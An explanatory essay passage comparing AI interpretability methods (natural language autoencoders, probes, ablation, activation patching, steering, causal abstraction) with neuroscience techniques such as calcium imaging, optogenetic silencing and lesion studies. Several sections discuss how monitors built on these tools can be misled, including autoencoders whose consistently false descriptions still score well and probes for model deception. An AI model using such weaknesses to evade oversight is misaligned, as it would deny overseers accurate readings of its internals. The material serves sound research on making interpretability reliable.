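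All of these rates concern claims about the text, which a reader could check without an NLA. An NLA is worth using for its claims about the model, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. Nobody has measured how often those claims are true, so they could be more or less accurate than claims about the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a post on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, lists reliable tests that are hard to game among the method's main needs.

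### Starting from false descriptions

If true claims help reconstruction, one might expect training for reconstruction to remove false ones. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by changing the descriptions that Claude supplied for the warm start.

The researchers first added an irrelevant statement to the end of each description, that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbaliser learned to repeat it. The statement disappeared within 100 steps of the main training, about an eighth of the total. It had taken up space in descriptions of limited length and, because it was always the same, gave the reconstructor no information. The researchers then asked Claude to express a love of Carthage in everything it wrote. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. Training can therefore remove at least some of what the warm start puts in.

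False statements were much harder to remove. The researchers asked Claude to write descriptions that were related to each text but wrong, and trained one NLA from these and another from normal descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged both NLAs' claims about each of 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it fitted the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
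| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two NLAs rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Training the normal NLA for reconstruction also made its descriptions less accurate than they were at the start.

Suppose a verbaliser writes "a text about cats" whenever the text is about dogs, and "a text about dogs" whenever it is about cats. The reconstructor can learn to swap them back, so the reconstruction can be perfect even though every description is false. Paraphrasing the description or translating it into French would not expose the error, because both preserve the false meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests rule out a code hidden in the wording, but not a consistent error in meaning.

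Another, simpler explanation may be that a few accurate words account for most of the score, so the rest of the description can be wrong with little effect on it. Even when Claude was told to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word seems to matter most for reconstruction. Another NLA, which learned only from the part of each description about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

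The experiment was limited to Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and to 20,000 training documents, where the standard recipe uses 100,000. A language model judged the claims against the text, since no record exists of what the activations really represent. A laboratory also would not deliberately begin with false descriptions. The Opus 4.6 NLA made true claims far more often than either NLA in this experiment, with a lower FVE of 0.61. The judges and scoring rules differed, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the contrast is a further sign that a higher FVE does not always mean more accurate claims. The study is good evidence that a high FVE does not guarantee true descriptions, but much weaker evidence about how often a large, carefully trained NLA is wrong.

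### A bright signal of uncertain meaning

A bright calcium indicator has the same limitation. Brightness makes a signal easy to measure, but it does not establish where the light comes from or what caused it. Fibre photometry in the striatum gives a strong, clear signal, and the 2022 recordings still found that it followed spiking poorly. A high FVE shows that a description carries a lot of information about an activation, as a bright trace may carry a lot of information about the tissue. Neither shows that the signal means what its reader assumes. (This comparison is an inference, and the papers on NLAs do not make it.)

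The reconstructor also resembles a forward model. An NLA looks for words that would produce the recorded activation, much as spike inference looks for spikes that fit a trace, and in both cases several answers can fit. But neuroscientists can fix part of their forward model in advance, by measuring the indicator's chemistry or recording a cell's spikes and fluorescence together. A reconstructor learns to interpret descriptions from the verbaliser's own output, so it adapts to the verbaliser's consistent errors.

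### Near misses

Someone monitoring a model with an NLA needs to tell a true description from one that is almost true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this using the reconstructor in place of a human monitor. The reconstructor turned two candidate descriptions into activations and selected the description whose activation was closer to the real one.

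The correct description beat a description from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. It beat a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That second result could easily be luck, since it comes from 35 test cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï treats the NLA's own description as the true one, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%.

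The difference follows from the training, which only requires a description to lead back to its own activation and doesn't penalise it for fitting a false account almost as well. Šekrst and Geld make the same argument in philosophical terms, saying that a description can identify a state without explaining what the state does, much as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them.

An obvious remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage to the training of NLAs for Qwen3-8B, in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded claims it could verify and penalised ones it could refute. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The only clear drawback was that the NLAs became somewhat worse at detecting concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

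Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague instead, and vague claims are harder to refute. For the same passage, an NLA trained without the reward described an indie music blog from Washington DC, while a separate NLA trained with it throughout described a "music listing involving release or artist context". The judge also had only the text and its possible continuations, so even the better version of this training doesn't directly reward being right about the model.

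More ordinary training does not always improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that results on all their tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention a sensible method for solving a maths problem and less useful for dating a passage of prose, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Do descriptions add anything to the text?

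An accurate description of an activation may still contain only information that a reader could get from the model's input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can infer the surrounding text from an activation and then answer the question from that text, as any language model could. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that verbalisation methods can succeed on benchmarks from earlier work without access to the target model's internals. Success on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method reads activations well.

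Bazzani and Mossing designed a stricter test. They chose properties that might help a model predict text but that it is poor at stating: the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that revealed the answer. Qwen3-8B then guessed each property under 32 wordings of the question, once from the document and once from an NLA's descriptions of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording.

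This suggests that the NLA can reveal information that the model has but does not report. It does not prove that the activation contained the finished answer, because the verbaliser is a capable language model and could have drawn some conclusions itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it read the documents directly, so for a small model, having a stronger model read the documents may work just as well, though this is not an option for the most capable models.

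Descriptions have so far been less helpful for predicting what a model will do. For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected surprising behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to test what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a piece of code would return. When the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

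They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 each conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE did not improve its predictions for either of the two models they studied. The tools sometimes helped, but about as often they missed the relevant information or misled it. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour itself. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

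## From a signal to a cause

Suppose a probe reads a property from a model's activations without error, or a perfect recording shows that part of a mouse's cortex becomes active before the mouse moves. Either result supports the claim that the information can be decoded. A stronger claim is that the system uses the information, meaning that its behaviour depends on it. A still stronger claim is that a component has a specific role, such as comparing two signals or passing one on.

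### A perfect probe for an ignored variable

Consider a tiny network that judges film reviews. Its input has two numbers: s, which is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and g, which is +1 for English and −1 for French. Its three hidden units take the values

h = (g, 0, s)

and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = s

A probe on h₁ identifies the language with 100% accuracy, including on reviews it has never seen. But the language doesn't affect the output, because the weight on h₁ is zero, and setting h₁ to 0 or 1,000 leaves every answer the same. A probe on h₃ identifies whether the review is favourable with the same accuracy, and setting h₃ to 0 changes every answer. The probes' scores are identical, so they cannot show which variable the network uses.

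Larger systems also carry information that they don't use for a given task. Hu and colleagues cite Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that language models can encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. They also cite an experiment on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

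Hu and colleagues propose a sequence of questions for getting from such signals to a mechanism. Researchers should first treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a feature, as a hypothesis. They should then ask whether the system uses the information, what role each component plays, how the roles fit together, and which findings hold when conditions change. Depending on the answers, they may need to go back and choose a different unit.

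Showing that a system uses a signal that can be decoded from its activity normally requires an intervention. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it, and neuroscientists make the same division between recording neurons and silencing them.

### Imaging and silencing in one task

In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) mapped where they could decode information during a task, then silenced the same areas to find out which ones the task depended on. A mouse with its head held still saw a striped grating on its left, its right, both sides or neither. It earned water by turning a wheel to bring the higher-contrast grating to the centre, or by holding the wheel still for 1.5 seconds if there was no grating. When the two gratings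 had equal contrast, the experimenters rewarded left and right turns at random.

The team used widefield calcium imaging to film the dorsal (upper) surface of the cortex in nine mice. Activity began in the primary visual cortex about 47 ms after a grating appeared and reached the secondary motor cortex, a frontal area, at about 98 ms. If the mouse was going to move, activity then spread across both hemispheres before the wheel began to turn at about 229 ms.

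The researchers tried to decode one variable at a time while holding the others constant. They compared the results with electrode recordings from 5,898 cortical neurons during the same task.

| Variable | Where imaging could decode it | Neurons that carried it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a grating was present | Visual and secondary motor cortex | 25% in primary visual cortex, 6% in secondary motor cortex |
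| Whether the mouse would move | Most of the dorsal cortex | 20% in somatosensory (touch) cortex, 15% in primary motor cortex, 12% in secondary motor cortex |
| Whether it would turn left or right | Nowhere | 2% to 3% in the same three areas |

The silencing experiment used mice whose inhibitory neurons fire in response to blue light and so suppress the cells around them. On about three-quarters of trials, a laser lit one of 52 sites from when the gratings appeared until the mouse responded.

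Silencing only two of the regions biased the mice's choices. When the gratings had equal contrast, silencing the visual cortex on one side reduced choices towards the opposite side by 35%, and silencing the secondary motor cortex reduced them by 22%. The mice behaved as if the grating on the opposite side were missing.

The primary motor cortex had some of the strongest signals about whether the mouse would move. If the decision to move depended on those signals, silencing the area should have made the mice hold still more often. It did not, even at nearly three times the usual laser power, though it lowered the wheel's peak speed by 21.2%. Across all the sites, the better the team could decode the grating from an area, the more silencing that area biased choices. How well they could decode movement was unrelated to whether silencing stopped the mice from moving.

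The researchers found further evidence by silencing areas with 25 ms pulses of light at different moments. Pulses to the visual cortex stopped affecting accuracy about 130 ms after the grating appeared, while pulses to the secondary motor cortex affected accuracy from 52 to 174 ms. The effect of silencing each area ended close to the time when the grating was easiest to decode from that area.

For the strongest test, the team built a model that computes the probability of each response from a weighted sum of activity in the visual and secondary motor cortex. They fitted the weights to the imaging data alone, then set one area's activity to zero to predict the effect of silencing it. The model predicted more turns in the wrong direction after silencing the visual cortex, but not after silencing the secondary motor cortex. A further silencing experiment gave similar results. Two maps might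 match by coincidence, but predictions made without any silencing data could easily have been wrong.

The finding about primary motor cortex is less conclusive because the laser silenced one site in one hemisphere at a time. Zatka-Haas and colleagues acknowledge that other areas may have compensated, or that the signal may control fine paw movements their cameras could not detect. Hu and colleagues describe such compensation in another frontal area of the mouse, where activity that prepared a movement recovered quickly after researchers silenced one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both. So the mice did not need the primary motor cortex on one side to decide to move, but the movement signal may still have a function.

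### From relevance to role

Silencing either the visual or the secondary motor cortex changed the mice's choices, so both areas are causally relevant. To find out what each area does, researchers need conditions in which different roles would produce different results.

*Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* (Coen, Sit and colleagues, 2023) created such conditions by adding sounds to a similar task. Silencing the visual cortex impaired choices about gratings but did not affect choices based on sound alone. Silencing the secondary motor cortex impaired both kinds of choice about equally. When the grating and the sound were on opposite sides, silencing the visual cortex made the mice respond faster, as if the conflict had disappeared, while silencing the secondary motor cortex made them respond more slowly.

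This pattern suggests that the visual cortex supplies evidence about the grating and the secondary motor cortex combines it with evidence from sound. Slower responses on every kind of trial could also mean that the secondary motor cortex helps prepare the movement, so the evidence that it combines sight and sound is less complete than the evidence that it is involved in the task.

Even in an area that a task depends on, some signals may not contribute to the decision. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) studied two visual areas in monkeys judging motion or shape. Injecting a drug that stops spikes worsened the monkeys' judgements, so the areas did contribute. The team also recorded the local field potential, an electrical signal that partly reflects the input to an area and persists when its neurons stop firing.

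Before the injection, two frequency bands of this signal weakly predicted the monkeys' choices, as measured by choice probability (0.5 is chance). After the injection, choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501 for the 70–150 Hz band but hardly changed for the 30–70 Hz band (0.526 before and 0.521 after). The 30–70 Hz choice signal therefore did not depend on local spikes. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal did not cause the choice. The result is stronger evidence that the signal came from outside the area, since the same input might affect the choice when the area's neurons can fire.

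### When silencing does too much

A sudden intervention can also make an area look more important than it is. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) studied adult zebra finches, which sing a fixed song they learned when young. A small brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, an area that controls the song's timing. When the team silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds' songs became variable and unstructured, like those of young birds starting to learn.

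The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five birds. When the birds resumed singing two days later, their songs were close to normal, which is evidence against the obvious conclusion that Nif helps produce the song. The birds had not sung in between, so they could not have relearned the song through practice.

To find out what happened in the meantime, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing had largely recovered by the third. Silencing Nif had apparently disrupted HVC by suddenly removing an input, and HVC then adjusted to the loss.

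Otchy and colleagues call an area like Nif permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but not information from it. An instructive area supplies information the behaviour depends on. The team found a similar discrepancy in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 ms apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but rats could still perform it after permanently losing that area. The researchers silenced and then permanently removed the area in one rat, and saw both results.

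A more recent experiment is consistent with a permissive role for Nif. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that shining light on Nif's connections to HVC for 200 ms during singing did not significantly change the measured song features in four birds. The contrast with the drug also suggests that the size and duration of a disturbance matter.

Permanent damage can mislead in the opposite direction. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals soon recover from losing either area but have lasting problems after losing both. A researcher who removed only one at a time might conclude that neither was important.

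Off-target effects could also have enlarged the biases that Zatka-Haas and colleagues measured. They argue that silencing the secondary motor cortex did not act through the visual cortex, because it was most disruptive about 50 ms after silencing the visual cortex had stopped having an effect. An effect on some area downstream of both is harder to rule out. But a general disruption would not obviously produce a bias that matched each site's information about the grating, so that match is better evidence of an instructive role than the size of the bias is.

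### Ablation and self-repair in networks

In a network, a researcher can remove one component without altering the others. The component is often an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer. The researcher runs the model on a text and records the logit of the correct next token, which is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. They then remove, or ablate, the head and run the model on the same text again. The change in the logit is the effect of the ablation.

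This effect can understate what the head was doing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and nothing else changes, removing it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the difference:

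self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Tests on several families of models, including one test on a million tokens of ordinary text, found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss of a head, so the model did better without that head.

Part of this happens without any other component taking over the head's work. Before computing logits, a language model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new factor S′ enlarges everything that remains. For a head whose output reaches only this final step,

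Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Removing one component can also change how others behave. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 Small on sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving something. Three heads copy that name to the output, and two later heads normally suppress it. When researchers removed the copying heads, the two later heads suppressed the name less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair, the model's compensation for the removal.

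Hu and colleagues present self-repair as the network counterpart of the songbird result, but silencing Nif made it look more important to the song than it was, while self-repair makes a head look less important than it is. Downstream breakage, Rushing and Nanda's term for later components working worse because an ablation has altered their input, is a closer match. Replacing a head's output with its average or with its output on another text may reduce this risk compared with setting it to zero, which can considerably change the scale of the residual stream.

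### Removing a property instead of a component

Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, which may include several kinds of information. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to remove one property, such as part of speech, and leave the rest. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property and then deletes the direction w that the probe uses:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

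After the researcher deletes the direction one probe found, a new probe may still find the property along another, so the researcher repeats the process until linear probes do no better than guessing. The model then continues its computation from the altered activations. If its predictions get much worse, and deleting the same number of random directions worsens them less, the model probably relied on something the procedure removed.

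Applying this method to h₁ in the review network would delete the language and leave every answer the same. According to Hu and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily indicate how much a property mattered to a real model's behaviour. But the method may leave a nonlinear trace of the property, and the directions it deletes may also carry other information that the model needs.

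### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on a source text into a run on a different base text, replacing information instead of removing it. A whole activation may carry several kinds of information, so a change in the output does not show which kind caused it.

A researcher can also patch along a single direction v of length 1:

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

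This changes how far the activation extends along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. One way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction so that patching it produces the desired change in the output.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activation while the model runs. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations for texts with a property and subtract the average for texts without it. The researcher then adds a multiple of this difference. A direction can also come from editing a verbaliser's description, as in the edits that changed a rhyme. If the behaviour changes as expected, the direction can influence it, but the model may not normally use that direction. For example, h₂ is always zero in the review network, but adding 1 to it raises the output by 2.

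### Can patching open an unused pathway?

Patching is supposed to avoid this weakness of steering because it uses values from a real input. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that patching along one direction can still activate a normally dormant pathway. They illustrated this with a three-unit network. The review network has the same output weights, so it can show the problem too.

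Take an unfavourable French review as the base, with h = (−1, 0, −1), and an unfavourable English one as the source, with h = (1, 0, −1). Patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the ignored language unit with the unit that is always zero. The patch adds (1, 1, 0), so the hidden units become (0, 1, −1) and the output is

0·0 + 2·1 + 1·(−1) = +1

The network now classifies the review as favourable. A researcher might conclude that the output depends on language, although it never does. The language unit's activity differs between the two reviews, and the patch transfers part of that difference to a unit that can change the output. Patching the whole hidden layer reveals the mistake, because the output then stays at −1.

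Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on the naming task, where the model has to choose between two names. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, patching along the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

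Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see such effects as facts about how a network represents information. They also doubted that the GPT-2 result showed much, because the patch changed the model's choice between the names only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure on the grounds that several components often share a task, so a component that moves the preference halfway is significant even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

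Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the first and third units both copy the input, but only the third affects the output. When the input is 1, patching in the third unit's value for an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, the output reached only 1.8, so the direction appeared illusory.

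That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. Rescaling the direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test does not distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions.

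The evidence from GPT-2 therefore matters more than the toy example. Both sides accept that a patch can have an effect that patching the whole layer does not. Wu and colleagues are right that this shows something about what the network can do. But the lack of an effect from patching the whole layer is good evidence that GPT-2 doesn't use this layer to track the order of the names in ordinary sentences, unless two real effects within the layer cancel out.

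### When a part has more effect than the whole

Researchers often treat a larger effect as better evidence that they have found the right direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show why this is unsafe. Split an activation into parts at right angles to one another. For small changes, patching the whole activation has the same effect as patching each part separately and summing the results:

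effect of whole = effect of part + effect of rest

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the review network, the misleading direction raises the output by 2 and the rest of the hidden layer lowers it by 2, so patching the whole layer doesn't change the output. The equation is exact there because the network is linear.

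Training can favour directions with such inflated effects. DAS usually minimises a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the patch makes the desired answer more likely, even beyond what the source text would produce. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, one direction was trained this way at the last step before the output. Patching it changed the model's verdict on film reviews three times as much as swapping the entire input did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

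Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, setting its target to the effect of swapping the input. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect close to that target. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole-activation patch at most of the sites they tested inside the networks, including some where that patch had no significant effect.

This also complicates the success that Makelov and colleagues reported with a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that they consider faithful to the model's computation. Patching it reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream at that point. The direction may still be the right one, but the extra 17 percentage points are not additional evidence for it.

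Patching the whole activation is a good comparison because it involves no training, but it can miss information the model uses. If two words carry the same information, patching one leaves that information intact in the other. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched either of two informative words in a review alone, the answer moved only about half as far as when they patched every position in the layer.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

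Causal abstraction extends patching to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm's intermediate variables, proposes where the network represents each one, and swaps the activity in those places between inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

To test whether a network implements a given algorithm, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into coordinates that stand for the algorithm's variables. They swap some of the coordinates and translate the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network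 that solves the task.

The proof assumes that the activations still distinguish every input and can lead to every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and set an activation that makes the network produce that output. The computation that the researcher meant to find in the network then happens in the map.

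Experiments showed that such maps can be learned in practice. On the naming task, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in Pythia language models with random weights, even though these models could not do the task at all. Linear maps tracked the model's ability more closely during training, although they sometimes scored higher than the model.

The map's low accuracy on test sentences with names absent from its training data exposed the problem. A researcher can therefore guard against an overly flexible map by testing it on new kinds of input and on a random network. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Researchers faced the same problem with flexible probes, and adding an intervention did not solve it.

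### What each result supports

The principles that Hu and colleagues propose are most useful for keeping researchers from treating a decodable signal as a cause, or a cause as an explanation. They help less with judging an intervention. Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether a system uses some information by selectively removing or changing it, but the songbird experiments and the dispute over patching show how hard it can be to know whether an intervention was selective. Researchers need to check that separately, for example by recording what else changed or by comparing a learned direction with the whole activation.

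What a researcher needs to show depends on the purpose. A monitor for deception can use information that is decodable, whether or not the model uses it, as long as the probe stays accurate. Someone who wants to make a model honest by deleting a direction needs evidence that the model uses that direction. Predicting how the model would deceive in a new situation requires knowing what role the information plays.

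| Result | Claim it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A probe is accurate on new examples | The information is decodable | The system may ignore it |
| Silencing or ablating a component changes behaviour | The behaviour depends on the component's normal activity | The intervention may have disrupted something else |
| Silencing or ablating a component changes nothing | The behaviour does not need that component alone | Other components may have compensated |
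| Patching a whole activation changes the output as expected | The activation carries information that affects the output | The information may be only a small part of it |
| Patching a learned direction changes the output as expected | The direction can affect the output | Training may have found a normally unused pathway |
| Steering changes behaviour as expected | The direction can influence the behaviour | The system may not normally use it |
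| Several interventions on new inputs produce a pattern predicted in advance | The component has the proposed role | A different role may predict the same pattern |

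## What full access to a network solves and what it leaves open

Most of the errors in calcium imaging come from the indicator, and AI researchers do not need one. They can read every activation and weight, repeat a run exactly, and intervene easily, so a critic could reasonably say that the comparison with AI fails from the start.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about how a network learns is hidden from AI researchers, so the main challenge for a theory is complexity rather than opacity.

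### Olah's list of advantages

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. It does not discuss calcium indicators, so the second column below is an inference.

| Advantage in an artificial network | Imaging problem that it removes |
|---|---|
| Researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs, without noise | Saturation, lag, missed spikes and light from neighbouring fibres |
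| They know every connection and its strength | None directly, but an indicator gives no information about wiring |
| Many neurons share the same weights, which leaves fewer distinct ones to study | The need to generalise from a small sample of cells |
| They can build an input from scratch to activate a chosen neuron | None directly, but it helps to show what the neuron detects |
| They can ablate or edit any part exactly | Imprecise silencing with light or drugs |
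| Everyone can study the same network | Losing cells between sessions, and differences between animals |

The third advantage, having fewer distinct neurons to study, is largest in image networks, where copies of one detector cover different parts of the picture. Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, while the human primary visual cortex has about 150 million. One team can examine 1,000 neurons individually, but large language models have far too many for that.

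The fourth advantage is feature visualisation, in which a researcher starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the neuron responds strongly. If a neuron seems to detect dogs' heads but the process produces only an ear, the neuron probably detects ears. The result depends on the constraints the researcher puts on the image. Neuroscientists have tried something similar, but they have to optimise the image on an artificial network that imitates the real neuron. The image may then contain details that excite the artificial network but not the real neuron.

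Olah's list is convincing about measurement but less so about understanding, because a perfect recording of a system does not explain what the system is doing. A fair test of whether standard analyses can explain it requires a system that people already understand.

### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran such a test on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the games as behaviours and each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike.

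They also knew what description a successful analysis would lead towards. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The first analysis sorted transistors by their connections in one region of the chip. This produced several apparent types, including one that stored information and one that controlled the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and global wiring.

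Next, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that some were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

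Tuning curves were also misleading. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present as examples had a direct role in setting it. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game, which also differed in brightness.

Other analyses produced results that looked like brain data. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet larger groups had strong joint patterns, as groups of neurons do. The average activity of each region had rhythms like those in brain recordings. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation and are of little use for working out how information flows.

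Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's, gave both right and wrong results. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. In *Donkey Kong*, it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

The last analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors together to six patterns over time. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the chip, but knowing that they exist does not explain how it processes instructions.

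Several of these analyses resemble methods used in AI research. Labelling a feature from the texts that activate it is much like drawing a tuning curve, and ablating one component at a time is much like disabling transistors. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that complete data will be enough for these methods to explain a network.

### Is a chip a fair test?

In the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between the 6502 chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading." A chip runs programs that are separate from its hardware, while a brain stores what it has learned in its connections. Brains also have many redundant circuits, and evolution shaped them over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Sejnowski sees no reason to expect methods for one to work on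 the other.

Jonas and Kording accept that these differences limit what the study can show about brains. They reply that both systems have many small units, specialised modules and memory, and that the chip should be easier to understand because it is small, deterministic and built from identical parts.

Sejnowski's objection is weaker for AI. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, has enough redundancy to compensate for some ablations, and was not designed part by part. In these respects it is more like a brain than a chip, but researchers have as much access to it as they do to the chip. For this reason, Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists should test their tools on artificial networks.

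The chip was also harder to explain in one way, because the games' instructions were stored in memory outside the processor. Even a complete account of the processor would not include the rules of *Donkey Kong*. By contrast, a language model's weights contain most of what a researcher wants to explain.

Another objection is that better analyses might have succeeded. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a research hospital, notes in its summary that Jonas and Kording did not try every existing method. Jonas and Kording agree that newer methods might help, and they suggest improvements. Disabling a transistor would be more informative if the experimenter could make the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could also look for them.

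AI researchers can give a model thousands of addition problems and nothing else, propose an algorithm, and test it with interventions. The chip study is good evidence against applying standard analyses to complex behaviour and hoping that an explanation will emerge. But people do understand the 6502, the chip it examined, so the study is much weaker evidence against experiments designed around a specific hypothesis.

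But researchers developing better methods need a reliable way to recognise a good explanation. Many AI researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that produces a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may capture only part of the computation and can be hard to validate. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested a standard score for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the full model's output. When they compared pairs of circuits from four automated search methods, the circuit that reproduced the behaviour less well scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They had complete access to the models, so missing data could not have caused these errors.

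### Important features with little activity

Many analyses assume that the features that account for most of the variation in a system's activity are also the most important. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tests this assumption in networks trained to compute known features.

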